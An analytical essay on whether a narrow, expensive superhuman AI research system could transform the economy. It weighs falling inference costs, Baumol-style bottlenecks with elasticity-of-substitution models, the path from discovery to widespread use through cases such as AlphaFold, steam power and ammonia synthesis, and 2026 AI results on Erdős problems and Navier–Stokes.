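In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Luke Emberson and David Roodman calculated the cost per question on five benchmarks, using the cheapest model that could reach each score. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese report on the study, an OpenAI model from early 2025 reached a certain score on hard science questions for $0.30 a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it less than 18 months later for $0.0004. By comparison, the cost of DNA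 sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year between 2001 and 2025.

The fall is fastest for new abilities. On average across the five benchmarks, the cost dropped by 66 per cent a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a score, and by 32 per cent a quarter (about 5-fold a year) two years later. If the rate slowed steadily from the first to the second, a 200-fold gap would close in about 20 months. The early drop may be faster because whoever reaches a new level first can charge extra until competitors catch up, though the study didn't test this. If so, some of the early drop comes from lower profits, and a developer without competitors could keep its price high for longer.

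Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. He estimated the change in list prices per token across the market for models of constant capability, rather than following the cheapest model that reached a given score. Other ways of handling errors in benchmark data gave falls of roughly 30 to 60 per cent a year. His price index didn't fall at all in the first seven months of 2026. When he followed the cheapest models above a fixed level of capability, token prices still fell by only 37 or 57 per cent a year, depending on the level. So the choice between the cheapest model and the whole market can't explain all of the difference. Counting tokens instead of completed tasks may explain more of it, since newer models can sometimes reach the same answer with fewer tokens.

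Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task as well, but in November 2026 he withdrew the result from an earlier version. He had only one set of token counts, from the summer of 2026, and had to assume that each model used the same number of tokens in every earlier month. Depending on the method, his revised estimates range from a fall of about 44 per cent a year to a rise of about 120 per cent, and all are consistent with no change. His data include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold figure.

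| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall | Time to close a 200-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Token price of reaching a given score | 9-fold to 900-fold | 2.4 years to 9 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 3.3 to 2.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost per question with the cheapest adequate model | 13-fold | 2.1 years |
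| Zhu | List price per token at constant capability | 1.7-fold | About 10 years |

Someone who wants a particular result cares about the total cost of getting it from the cheapest adequate system. The estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Epoch AI in 2026 come closest to measuring this. They suggest that the example system's cost would fall to $25 an hour in roughly two to three and a half years. But they are based on test questions with known answers. Nobody has measured how quickly the price of original research falls, and it could well fall more slowly.

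### Why the best system may stay expensive

Ord expects high running costs to be a lasting burden. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) sets out his argument and replies to it. Developers have recently improved their models partly through reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful answers. Ord argues that this helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, which users pay for every time. He also estimated from charts OpenAI published with its model o1 that developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer. If he is right, developers can't easily avoid high running costs by training more.

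Epoch AI agrees that difficult new tasks can be expensive at first, but expects the cost of any given ability to fall 5- to 10-fold a year. Ord's comparison of agents' running costs used models that were among the best available at their release, so it couldn't show how the price of an ability changed afterwards. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025 o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent, and in December GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about 3-fold in eight months, or about 5-fold a year. Epoch AI also puts little weight on the 10,000-fold estimate, because Ord based it on a few points from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis.

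The paper describes some limits to its forecast. Developers often cut costs by training a small model to imitate a large one, but these small models seem more brittle, and below some size they may be unable to act as capable general agents. They also tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so the measured fall in cost may overstate how much cheaper useful work has become.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, since Ord is mainly concerned with the newest abilities and Epoch AI with what happens to their price later. Gundlach and colleagues found both trends in the same data. The cost of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best model available rose 3- to 18-fold. In their example, computing becomes 10 times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, so the better score costs 10 times as much as the old one did.

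So by the time the example system costs $25 an hour, the best system available may cost $5,000 or more. Anyone who needs the most capable machine, perhaps because a rival has one, will have to keep paying a high price. Forecasters who expect the newest abilities to bring about transformation therefore can't assume that falling prices will make cost irrelevant.

### The price of solving ARC-AGI-1

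The price of one ability can fall far, as it has on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one. In December 2024 OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task running a preview of o3 on it at a high setting, according to the early figure that Gundlach and colleagues cite. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at $0.52 a task, a result verified by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test. By these figures, the price fell nearly 6,000-fold in less than two years. ARC Prize later revised its estimate of o3's cost upward, and if o3 cost $30,000 a task, the price fell nearly 58,000-fold.

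People can solve these puzzles, so the wage test applies. A person who takes five minutes to solve one costs about $2 at $25 an hour. At $3,000, o3 cost more than a thousand times as much as that person, while Gemini costs about a quarter as much. Judging by o3's price alone would have led someone to expect the ability to stay expensive for much longer than it did.

The fall in the cost of solving these puzzles is weak evidence that a machine scientist would get cheaper in the same way. The puzzles are short and have known answers, and developers knew that people would judge their models by them. The fall also looks steeper because it is measured from an expensive setting. When ordinary models became able to solve the puzzles cheaply, the world didn't change much, because hardly anyone needs them solved.

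### Mistakes in comparing costs

A task can cost more even when the price per token falls. If the price halves but a new model uses ten times as many tokens, the task costs five times as much. Total token counts can also mislead, because some types of token cost more than others. In one set of runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the text the model wrote made up less than 4 per cent of the tokens but 54 per cent of the cost. Input that the provider had already processed and stored made up 90 per cent of the tokens but 27 per cent of the cost.

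Leaving out failed runs makes AI look cheaper than it is. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents to do professional work, calculates the average cost per task using only runs that finished without a technical error, and it excludes any task that no run finished. This is reasonable for comparing how much computing different models use, but a customer would also have to pay for the crashed runs. Suppose every run costs $10, a fifth of them crash, and half of the rest give a wrong answer. Each correct answer then costs $25 on average, although the average cost of a finished run is only $10.

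A price trend for an old ability also may not apply to a new one. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites a Stanford finding that the price of using a model at GPT-3.5's level fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. The same 280-fold fall would bring the example system from $5,000 to about $18 an hour in two years. But rates differ widely even within a single test. On the science questions that Gundlach and colleagues studied, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. The example system's price also can't start falling until someone has built it, so a forecaster has to estimate when the $5,000 version will arrive before estimating when it will cost $25.

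## Checking how far unautomated tasks hold back growth

Someone who expects an AI result to transform the economy has to consider the rest of the economy, not just whether the result is worth its price to a buyer. Most output depends on many tasks at once, so the tasks AI cannot do may limit the gains from the tasks it does superbly. This is the strongest economic argument that transformative AI has to be broad.

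### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noted that when productivity rises quickly in some industries and slowly in others, the slow ones can hold back the whole economy. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* illustrates this with an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times as fast but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because a think-piece is a poor substitute for a building. Construction then takes up a growing share of spending.

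Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, and it can be seen in American prices. Technology made televisions and food cheaper and raised average wages. But people still wanted health care and education, which need a lot of labour, so those services became relatively expensive and now take a larger share of income.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones later applied the idea to AI, which they treated as the latest stage of a long process of automation. They argued that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". This would explain why growth didn't speed up as machines took over more and more tasks. In their model, growth can remain modest even when AI does nearly everything, but it can become explosive if AI does every task needed to produce both goods and ideas.

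### A ceiling on output

A simple model shows how much the remaining tasks matter. Suppose an economy consists of many equally important tasks, all done by people, and that people at first do one unit of each. Economists often combine tasks like this:

Y = [average of y^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

Here Y is total output, y is the amount of each task done, and s is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to another, firms use about s per cent more of it relative to the other.

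When s is 0.5, output is 1 divided by the average of 1/y across tasks. Suppose AI makes half the tasks free and unlimited. For those tasks 1/y falls to zero, and for the rest it stays at 1, so the average is 0.5 and output doubles. Further improvements to the AI can't raise output, because the supply of its tasks is already unlimited. But if the people who used to do those tasks move to the remaining ones, twice as many people do each remaining task. For the remaining tasks 1/y then falls to 0.5, so the overall average falls to 0.25 and output is four times its original level.

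The general formulas, for a fraction f of tasks made free and unlimited and s below 1, are:

- if workers stay put, output rises by a factor of (1−f)^(−s/(1−s))
- if workers move to the remaining tasks, it rises by a factor of (1−f)^(−1/(1−s))

Each cell below gives the factor if workers stay put, then the factor if they move.

| Share of tasks made free | s = 0.3 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
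| 5% | 1.02 or 1.08 | 1.05 or 1.11 | 1.23 or 1.29 |
| 50% | 1.3 or 2.7 | 2 or 4 | 16 or 32 |
| 90% | 2.7 or 27 | 10 or 100 | 10,000 or 100,000 |

The elasticity, s, largely determines what share of tasks AI has to take over. For output to rise tenfold, with workers moving to the remaining tasks, AI would have to take over more than 80 per cent of tasks if s is 0.3, 68 per cent if it is 0.5, and only 37 per cent if it is 0.8. If s is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of a single task would make output unlimited.

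Whether workers move to other jobs can matter as much as what the AI does. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, imagine machines becoming infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of American output. With s at 0.3, they find that output would rise by less than a fifth. But this calculation assumes that everyone who used to do that work stays idle. If they moved to the remaining work and were equally good at it, the formula for workers who move would give a rise of nearly 80 per cent. The actual rise would probably be between these two figures, and closer to the higher one after a generation than after a year, because it takes time for a programmer to retrain as a nurse.

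When tasks differ in importance, f should be a share of total spending rather than of the number of tasks. Software accounts for only about 2 per cent of American output, so Jones and Tonetti calculate that automating it with infinitely productive machines would add about 2 per cent to output if s were 0.5, and less if s were 0.3.

### How easily one task replaces another

Jones and Tonetti think 0.3 is a reasonable value for s. Economists have long estimated how easily firms replace workers with machines. One review of this research argues for an elasticity of about 0.3, while recent studies put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits on s because they partly reflect firms automating more tasks.

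They also point out that computers' share of American business income has fallen from about 4.3 per cent at the end of the 1990s to 3 per cent, even though a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. This fits an elasticity below 1, which means that when something gets much cheaper, spending on it falls as a share of the total. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* similarly predicts that if AI remains a tool that people have to use, its share of income will shrink towards zero as it becomes abundant.

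This is good evidence about price changes economies have already experienced, but weaker evidence about superhuman machines, because nobody has seen how firms reorganise when a whole class of mental work becomes almost free. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use a value of 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1. A confident prediction of a low ceiling therefore depends on a number that economists haven't settled.

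### The ceiling for the example system

The example system does theory, design and programming, so firms would use it most in research and development. On Erdil and Barnett's figures, research labour makes up about a twentieth of employers' spending on labour. If we assume, generously, that the system could do all of that research work and that labour were the only cost in the economy, f would be 5 per cent. With s at 0.5, output would rise by 5 per cent if the displaced researchers did nothing else, and by 11 per cent if they took up other work.

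Even these small gains assume that the system is free. If it costs $5,000 an hour and a researcher costs $100 an hour, firms save money by replacing researchers with it only if it does more than 50 hours of a researcher's work in an hour. If it does 100 hours' worth, it halves the cost of research labour, which saves about 2.5 per cent of total costs.

If the system were just another source of labour, this would nearly refute the narrow view. But the calculation counts research only as work that firms pay for. People who hold the narrow view can accept the 5 per cent ceiling and still argue that the system's discoveries will transform the economy by making everyone else more productive.

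### Bottlenecks in producing ideas

Aghion, Jones and Jones anticipated this reply by applying the same reasoning to research. Producing an idea also takes many tasks, and researchers may have to wait for the rest even if a machine does some of them brilliantly. In The Gradient's example, research consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids into test tubes. If AI does all the summarising, people still have to do the pipetting before anyone can write the next paper. A bottleneck can also be mental. Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at great speed, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

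Suppose the example system can do half the tasks in research, its work is free, and s is 0.5. By the formula, research can then go twice as fast, or four times as fast if researchers move to the remaining tasks. In the model that Korinek and colleagues use, however, this wouldn't raise growth permanently, because new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. With their figures, permanently doubling research effort would at first double the growth of the stock of ideas, from about 1.7 to 3.3 per cent a year. Growth would then slowly return to its old rate, leaving the stock about 27 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. Quadrupling research effort would leave it about 62 per cent larger.

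Those gains are substantial but fall well short of another industrial revolution. The narrow view therefore needs a further assumption, such as that the system does nearly all research, that its discoveries are much more valuable than ordinary ones, or that they help automate further tasks. Korinek and colleagues leave out the last possibility, since research in their model makes people more productive without automating anything. They accept that this probably makes their estimate of what AI adds through research too low.

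The Gradient also quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project that no student can leave until everyone has finished. He concludes that if some steps resist automation, "we get no acceleration at all". This is too strong as a forecast for the next few decades. If AI automates a fixed set of tasks and then stops, growth eventually returns to normal, but it can accelerate for a long time while AI is automating more tasks.

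### What fuller models predict

Jones and Tonetti use American history to test whether growth depends on automating a broad range of tasks. They estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, at least 87 per cent of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. If this is right, better machines mattered mainly because firms kept finding new tasks for them, which is a reason not to expect much from a machine that becomes extraordinary at a fixed set of tasks.

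This estimate is fragile, however, because the authors used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to judge which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true pace of automation was half of what the tool estimated, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The historical case that automation must be broad would then be much weaker.

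They also simulate two futures. In the first, machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business since 1950, and growth rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and becomes explosive before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

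The two versions differ mainly in how fast automation spreads. Machines at first take over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks a year in the slow version and 4 per cent in the fast one. The authors give an approximate formula for the strength of the feedback between growth and automation:

Φ ≈ (g + x/(1−s)) ÷ G

where g is the yearly improvement in people's own productivity (0.5 per cent), x is the share of remaining human tasks automated each year, and G is the growth of total output (3 per cent). If Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth explodes, provided that the share of tasks needing people keeps shrinking towards zero. The slow version comes out at about 1 and the fast one at about 2. By this formula the dividing line is at roughly 1.75 per cent of remaining tasks a year. A machine that masters a few tasks and then stops raises x only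 briefly, however good it is at them.

The paper is still a draft, and its numbers may change. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites it as predicting that output would be only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and attributes much of the disagreement over AI and growth to how seriously people take bottlenecks. But some optimists mainly dispute the timing. The post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, against 13 per cent in the fastest scenario it attributes to Jones, largely because it predicts earlier automation. Someone can expect explosive growth soon and still agree that it requires automating a broad range of tasks.

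The scenarios that Korinek and colleagues built for the Anthropic Institute cover a much shorter period. They assume that AI affects only cognitive work, that robots do not advance rapidly, and that s is 0.5.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the work people did before AI that now involves AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
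| Output compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Stock of ideas compared with no AI | 0.07% larger | 0.2% larger | 0.6% larger |

These scenarios are illustrations, with no probabilities attached. The extreme one still shows that growth can become very fast before AI does most paid work. It also shows the bottleneck's effect on wages, which end up 34 per cent higher than they would have been in occupations that AI doesn't affect, and 11.5 per cent lower in cognitive occupations. But the AI in this scenario does almost half of today's cognitive work, so it is far broader than the example system. Jones also co-wrote both this paper and the one with Tonetti, so they are not independent evidence that bottlenecks matter.

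Erdil and Besiroglu get faster growth in *Explosive growth from AI automation* by assuming that AI can replace workers across the economy. The economy can then use its output to build more workers as well as more machines. In one of their models, output grows by more than 30 per cent a year without technological progress, provided an AI worker is cheap enough to build. If a fifth of income is invested, each worker can cost at most about $15,000. They estimate that the actual cost is roughly the same, based on the price of computing and a guess at how much computing the human brain does.

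In another of their models, which includes research, growth keeps accelerating even if doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raises output by only about 60 per cent, because part of the extra output funds research into new ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They complain that many people who point to bottlenecks never say how much growth those bottlenecks would allow. The complaint is fair, because a ceiling of 100 times today's output would do little to reassure people who fear sudden change. But their results concern AI that is both broad and cheap, and the example system is neither. Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) also covers broad automation, and Korinek and colleagues group it with studies of AGI-driven growth, which they consider the best comparison for their extreme scenario.

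Even full automation doesn't remove every bottleneck. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that physical capital, such as computing hardware and robots, would become the scarce input. Growth could still be very fast, because an economy can build robots much faster than it can raise people.

### Three ways around a bottleneck

A superhuman system might make a bottleneck task unnecessary without being able to do it. For example, it might design a building that machines can make in a factory and a small crew can assemble in a day, so the shortage of skilled builders no longer matters. Jones and Tonetti allow for this kind of change. They treat it as a new procedure for an old task, as when farmers went from tilling by hand to using an ox and plough, and then a tractor.

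This reply works only if the invention removes the bottleneck rather than moving it elsewhere. A better design still needs planning permission, and The Gradient notes that housing, energy, transport and health care, which make up over a third of the American economy, combine complicated physical work with heavy regulation. The gain also depends on how many bottlenecks remain. If s is 0.5 and workers move to the remaining tasks, automating 10 per cent of tasks instead of 5 raises the ceiling from 1.11 to 1.23 times the original output, while automating 95 per cent instead of 90 raises it from 100 to 400 times. So the example system can't raise output much by removing a few bottlenecks unless its inventions eventually reach most of the economy.

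Another reply is that new goods change which tasks matter. If AI produced better entertainment, people might buy more of it and spend less on travel or restaurants. This would weaken the bottleneck if the new goods were good substitutes for the old ones and took little human work to make. Either condition could fail. AI films don't replace housing, and new products can create new human tasks, as computers created repair work. Jones and Tonetti keep the list of tasks fixed. They also explored a version in which new goods can bring new tasks, and report that it gives many of the same predictions, but they leave a proper study of it to later work.

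In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a more general reply, in which a society of AIs tries to predict how fast an economy run by humans could grow. The AIs might list everything that humans can't do and conclude that growth must be slow. They would be wrong, because humans built an economy around what they can do. By the same reasoning, a list of what AI can't do may be a poor guide to how fast an economy built around AI could grow.

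This is a good objection to treating every human ability as essential. A task may seem indispensable only because people were available to do it when firms designed their methods. But the comparison works only if the AI's abilities are enough to run some kind of economy. Humans could grow food, build shelter and make tools before they had machines. The example system depends on people for nearly everything physical, including making its chips and repairing its power supply. Christiano's argument therefore applies much more strongly to an AI with broad but unusual abilities than to a narrow one.

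### Misreading the ceiling

People often mistake a one-time rise in output for permanently faster growth. Suppose AI automates half of all tasks over 20 years, workers move to the other half, and s is 0.5. Output quadruples, which adds about 7 per cent a year to growth if the rise is steady, and then the extra growth stops. A forecaster who assumed it would last 60 years would predict that AI raises output 64-fold rather than fourfold. The 15 per cent growth in the extreme scenario needs the same caution, because much of it comes from AI spreading quickly to new work. In the simulations where 3 per cent of tasks always need people, growth accelerates for decades but eventually falls to 0.5 per cent a year.

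A one-time rise in output could still be transformative, because Karnofsky's definition doesn't require growth to stay high for ever. A permanent tenfold increase, for example, could be as large a change as the industrial revolution. To rule out a system as transformative, a sceptic has to show that the rise would be small, by estimating the share of tasks automated, the elasticity of substitution between tasks and how easily workers can move.

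Treating today's tasks as fixed can also make the limit on growth look lower than it is. In 1800 most people worked on farms, so an economist of the time could have argued that unlimited cheap cloth would never make anyone rich, since cloth can't replace food. That would have been right about cloth but a poor forecast of the next two centuries, because machines took over most of the farm work as well. A calculation based on today's tasks shows what AI could add if nothing else changed. Using it as a forecast for 2060 requires arguing that no invention will remove the important bottlenecks before then.

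Finally, the ceiling limits how much AI can increase production, but not how much damage it can do. Bottlenecks slow the benefits of AI, but Jones points out that they may bring some of the dangers sooner, because damaging one essential part of a system can be enough to stop the whole system. An AI that is superhuman only at software might add little to national output, but someone could still use it to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

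## Judging whether scientific discoveries could be enough

The example system can't do most of the tasks that limit output, so the argument that it could still transform the economy depends on what people would do with its discoveries.

### Why a discovery can repay a very high cost

A lathe can serve only one workshop at a time, but any number of workshops can follow the same design at once. Economists call things like designs non-rival, and Paul Romer built a theory of growth on them in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990). Suppose a firm builds an exact copy of its factory and hires the same number of workers to run it. Output doubles without any new ideas, because both factories can use the same designs. If the firm improves its designs as well, output more than doubles. With A for the stock of ideas and X for everything physical, including workers' time, the argument is:

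F(A, 2X) = 2 × F(A, X), and therefore F(2A, 2X) > 2 × F(A, X)

Ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. A high hourly price is therefore a weak objection to a machine whose discoveries are useful to enough people, though this doesn't establish that the machine would make such discoveries. Applying an idea also takes steel, builders and patients, which are rival. For example, a crew building one reactor can't build another at the same time.

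Chatterji and colleagues suggest that transformative AI might end the long trend of new ideas becoming more expensive to find. But they have in mind a much broader AI than the example system, which might soon run short of important questions it can answer without new data.

### What limits the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei made the best-known optimistic case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he predicted that powerful AI could give biology and medicine 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10 years. He has an interest in the prediction, since his company sells AI, but he also asked what discovery needs besides intelligence. Chatterji and colleagues list the five limits he named:

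- the speed of the outside world, since cells divide and animals age at their own pace
- the need for data, since a brilliant physicist can't replace a measurement that nobody has made
- intrinsic complexity, since small errors make some systems unpredictable after a short time
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials
- physical laws, such as the speed of light

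Amodei expected most of these limits to loosen as AI found ways around them, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what had previously required live animals. Only physical laws are absolute limits. But the AI in his essay can direct laboratory work as well as plan it. The example system would depend on people to run its experiments, so most of his limits would hold it back more.

In *Genius on Demand* (2025), Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model what happens when AI makes genius plentiful. They distinguish routine knowledge workers, who apply existing knowledge, from geniuses, who create new knowledge. Agrawal and colleagues explain in their introduction to the conference volume that, in the model, firms at first underuse the extra genius because managers have designed most work so that nobody has to solve a new kind of problem. Firms benefit more once they have redesigned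 the work. The value of more genius therefore depends on the demand for solving hard problems.

That demand matters less for a system that costs $5,000 an hour, because such a system needs only a few buyers with very valuable problems. But in the same volume, Benjamin Jones argues that experiments, regulatory approval and adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. He concludes that covering many tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few.

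### From finding to widespread use

Before a discovery changes how people live, someone has to find it, others have to verify it, firms have to build whatever it requires, and people have to start using it. How much the example system could help depends on the discovery.

| Discovery | Find | Verify | Build | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Large speed-up | Large speed-up, if a computer can check it | Nothing to build | Little help, since mathematicians still have to understand it |
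| Computer algorithm | Large speed-up | Large speed-up for tests that run on a computer | Large speed-up | Some help, by adapting it to existing software |
| Drug | Some speed-up, but laboratories limit it | Little help, since patients have to try it | Some help with designing the manufacturing process | Little help |
| Power plant | Large speed-up for the design | Some help, through simulation | Little help, unless the design is easier to build | Little help |

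Speeding up only the first stage, finding, speeds up the whole process by a smaller factor. If finding takes a fraction p of the total time, and a machine does it k times as fast, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/k) times as fast. Suppose a drug takes 3 years to find, 8 to verify, 1 to start manufacturing and 3 to reach most of the patients who need it. Even if finding it took no time, the whole process would be only 1.25 times as fast, and the drug would reach those patients after 12 years instead of 15.

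Choosing better drug candidates could matter more than finding them faster. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials wins approval. If the system's designs raised that to three in ten, the same number of trials would produce three times as many approved drugs. A more effective drug can also need a smaller trial, because the number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei argued that trials are slow partly because most drugs have such small effects. But detecting a rare side effect takes many patients however well the drug works, and detecting a delayed one takes years. Nobody has yet shown that a system without a laboratory could choose candidates well enough to achieve these gains.

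### What AlphaFold changed

Scientists have used one narrow superhuman system, the protein-shape predictor AlphaFold, for several years. A protein's shape largely determines what it does in the body. Before AlphaFold, researchers usually had to find the shape by experiment, for example by firing X-rays at crystals of the protein. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), Jumper, Evans and colleagues noted that determining one structure could take months or years, and that researchers had done so for only about 100,000 unique proteins, out of billions of known sequences. By 2022, DeepMind and its partners had put more than 200 million predicted structures online for anyone to use.

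For many proteins, researchers could search a free database of AlphaFold's predictions instead of waiting a long time for an experimental structure. But AlphaFold depended on earlier experiments, because it learned from structures that laboratories had collected over half a century. Terwilliger and colleagues compared its predictions with experimental data and concluded that they are useful hypotheses, which speed up experimental work but do not replace it.

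In medicine, AlphaFold mainly changed how research begins. Researchers studying a disease can look up the likely shape of a protein and consider where a drug might attach to it. But they can't learn from the shape whether the body will absorb the drug or whether it will damage the liver, and regulators still require trials. At the end of 2025, no well-known drug that began with an AlphaFold prediction had been approved. This is only weak evidence against AlphaFold, because a drug that researchers began developing in 2021 would usually still be in trials in 2026, but it shows how long even a very successful discovery tool can take to affect patients.

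AlphaFold's influence also depended on its low running cost. If each prediction had cost $5,000, the price of one hour of the example system, the 200 million predictions in its database would have cost $1 trillion. Anyone can reuse a predicted structure, but biologists need a different one for each protein. At that price, researchers would have paid for predictions of only the most important proteins.

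### Whether a single invention ever made a revolution

Steam power is the usual example of an invention that transformed an economy. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated its effect using growth accounting, which divides growth among its sources. He found that steam added only about 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Its contribution peaked at about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870, roughly a century after James Watt patented his improved engine. By then engineers had developed high-pressure engines, railways and steamships.

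These estimates are good evidence that a single invention is unlikely to transform an economy quickly. They don't show that steam was unimportant, because most of its effect on British growth came after 1830. Growth accounting also can't show which later inventions would not have existed without steam.

An invention adds less when people already have a good alternative. The Gradient cites the economic historian Robert Fogel, who found that railways contributed little to growth because they were only slightly better than canals and roads. A reactor designed by the example system should likewise get credit only for its advantage over the power plant people would otherwise have built.

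No single invention seems to have caused either the agricultural or the industrial revolution. People in several parts of the world domesticated different plants and animals over thousands of years, and many early cotton mills ran on water power rather than steam. A stronger candidate is the later process that Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia for fertiliser. In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world* (2008), Erisman, Sutton and colleagues estimated that this fertiliser fed nearly half of the world's population. Haber demonstrated the reaction in 1909 and BASF opened a factory in 1913, but most of the growth in fertiliser use came after 1945. Farmers also needed new crop varieties and irrigation to get the full benefit.

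People who hold the narrow view can reply that a machine able to make one such discovery would probably make others, so its discoveries should be compared with all the major inventions of the industrial revolution together. The reply is reasonable, but it commits them to a system that makes important discoveries in energy, materials, medicine and transport. The system could have few skills, but they would have to work across many subjects, most of which depend heavily on experiments.

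### What mathematical discoveries cost in 2026

The clearest evidence that AI can make discoveries comes from mathematics. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces a test of 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of such problems, chose ones he considered difficult and significant. Five AI models each got one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours of working time per attempt. They had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, one for $218 and one for $247, and the other four models solved none.

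Those prices leave out the failed attempts. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 for each problem it solved. Epoch AI's further attempts, with larger budgets, raised the number of solved problems to five. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or over $44,000 per solved problem, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. That might be a good price for a laboratory that would be happy with a solution to any of the 68 problems, but it would be a poor guide for someone who needed a particular one solved, because Astra never solved the other 63.

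The test may also understate what Astra can discover, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. One earlier AI proof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines long in Lean. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

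OpenAI had already spent far more on a single problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and for about 90 years mathematicians had been unable to determine whether the equations allow a smooth three-dimensional flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that about 10,000 AI agents had proved that they do, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The agents took 88 hours to find the proof, and Astra took another 17 to put it into Lean and check it. OpenAI's researchers gave the agents some guidance by providing the solution to a related problem and passing useful findings from one group of agents to another.

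OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the output from all the problems OpenAI attempted, about 300 billion tokens, would have cost $15 million at Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost $6.5 million. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers only $1 million for solving Navier–Stokes, one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, and OpenAI said it didn't intend to claim the money.

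The Navier–Stokes result was expensive, but it isn't clearly an example of a system with a very high running cost, because each hour of work was probably cheap. If 10,000 agents had worked for the full 88 hours, the cost at Astra's prices would have been about $7 per agent-hour. If they had worked only a tenth of those hours, it would have been about $74. OpenAI used a more capable model than Astra, which may cost more to run, but the price would have to be many times higher to approach $5,000 an hour. The total came to millions because OpenAI bought so much work at once.

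### How far others have confirmed the results

A computer check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but people still have to confirm that the code states the problem they wanted to solve and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). They also have to check that the result is new. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

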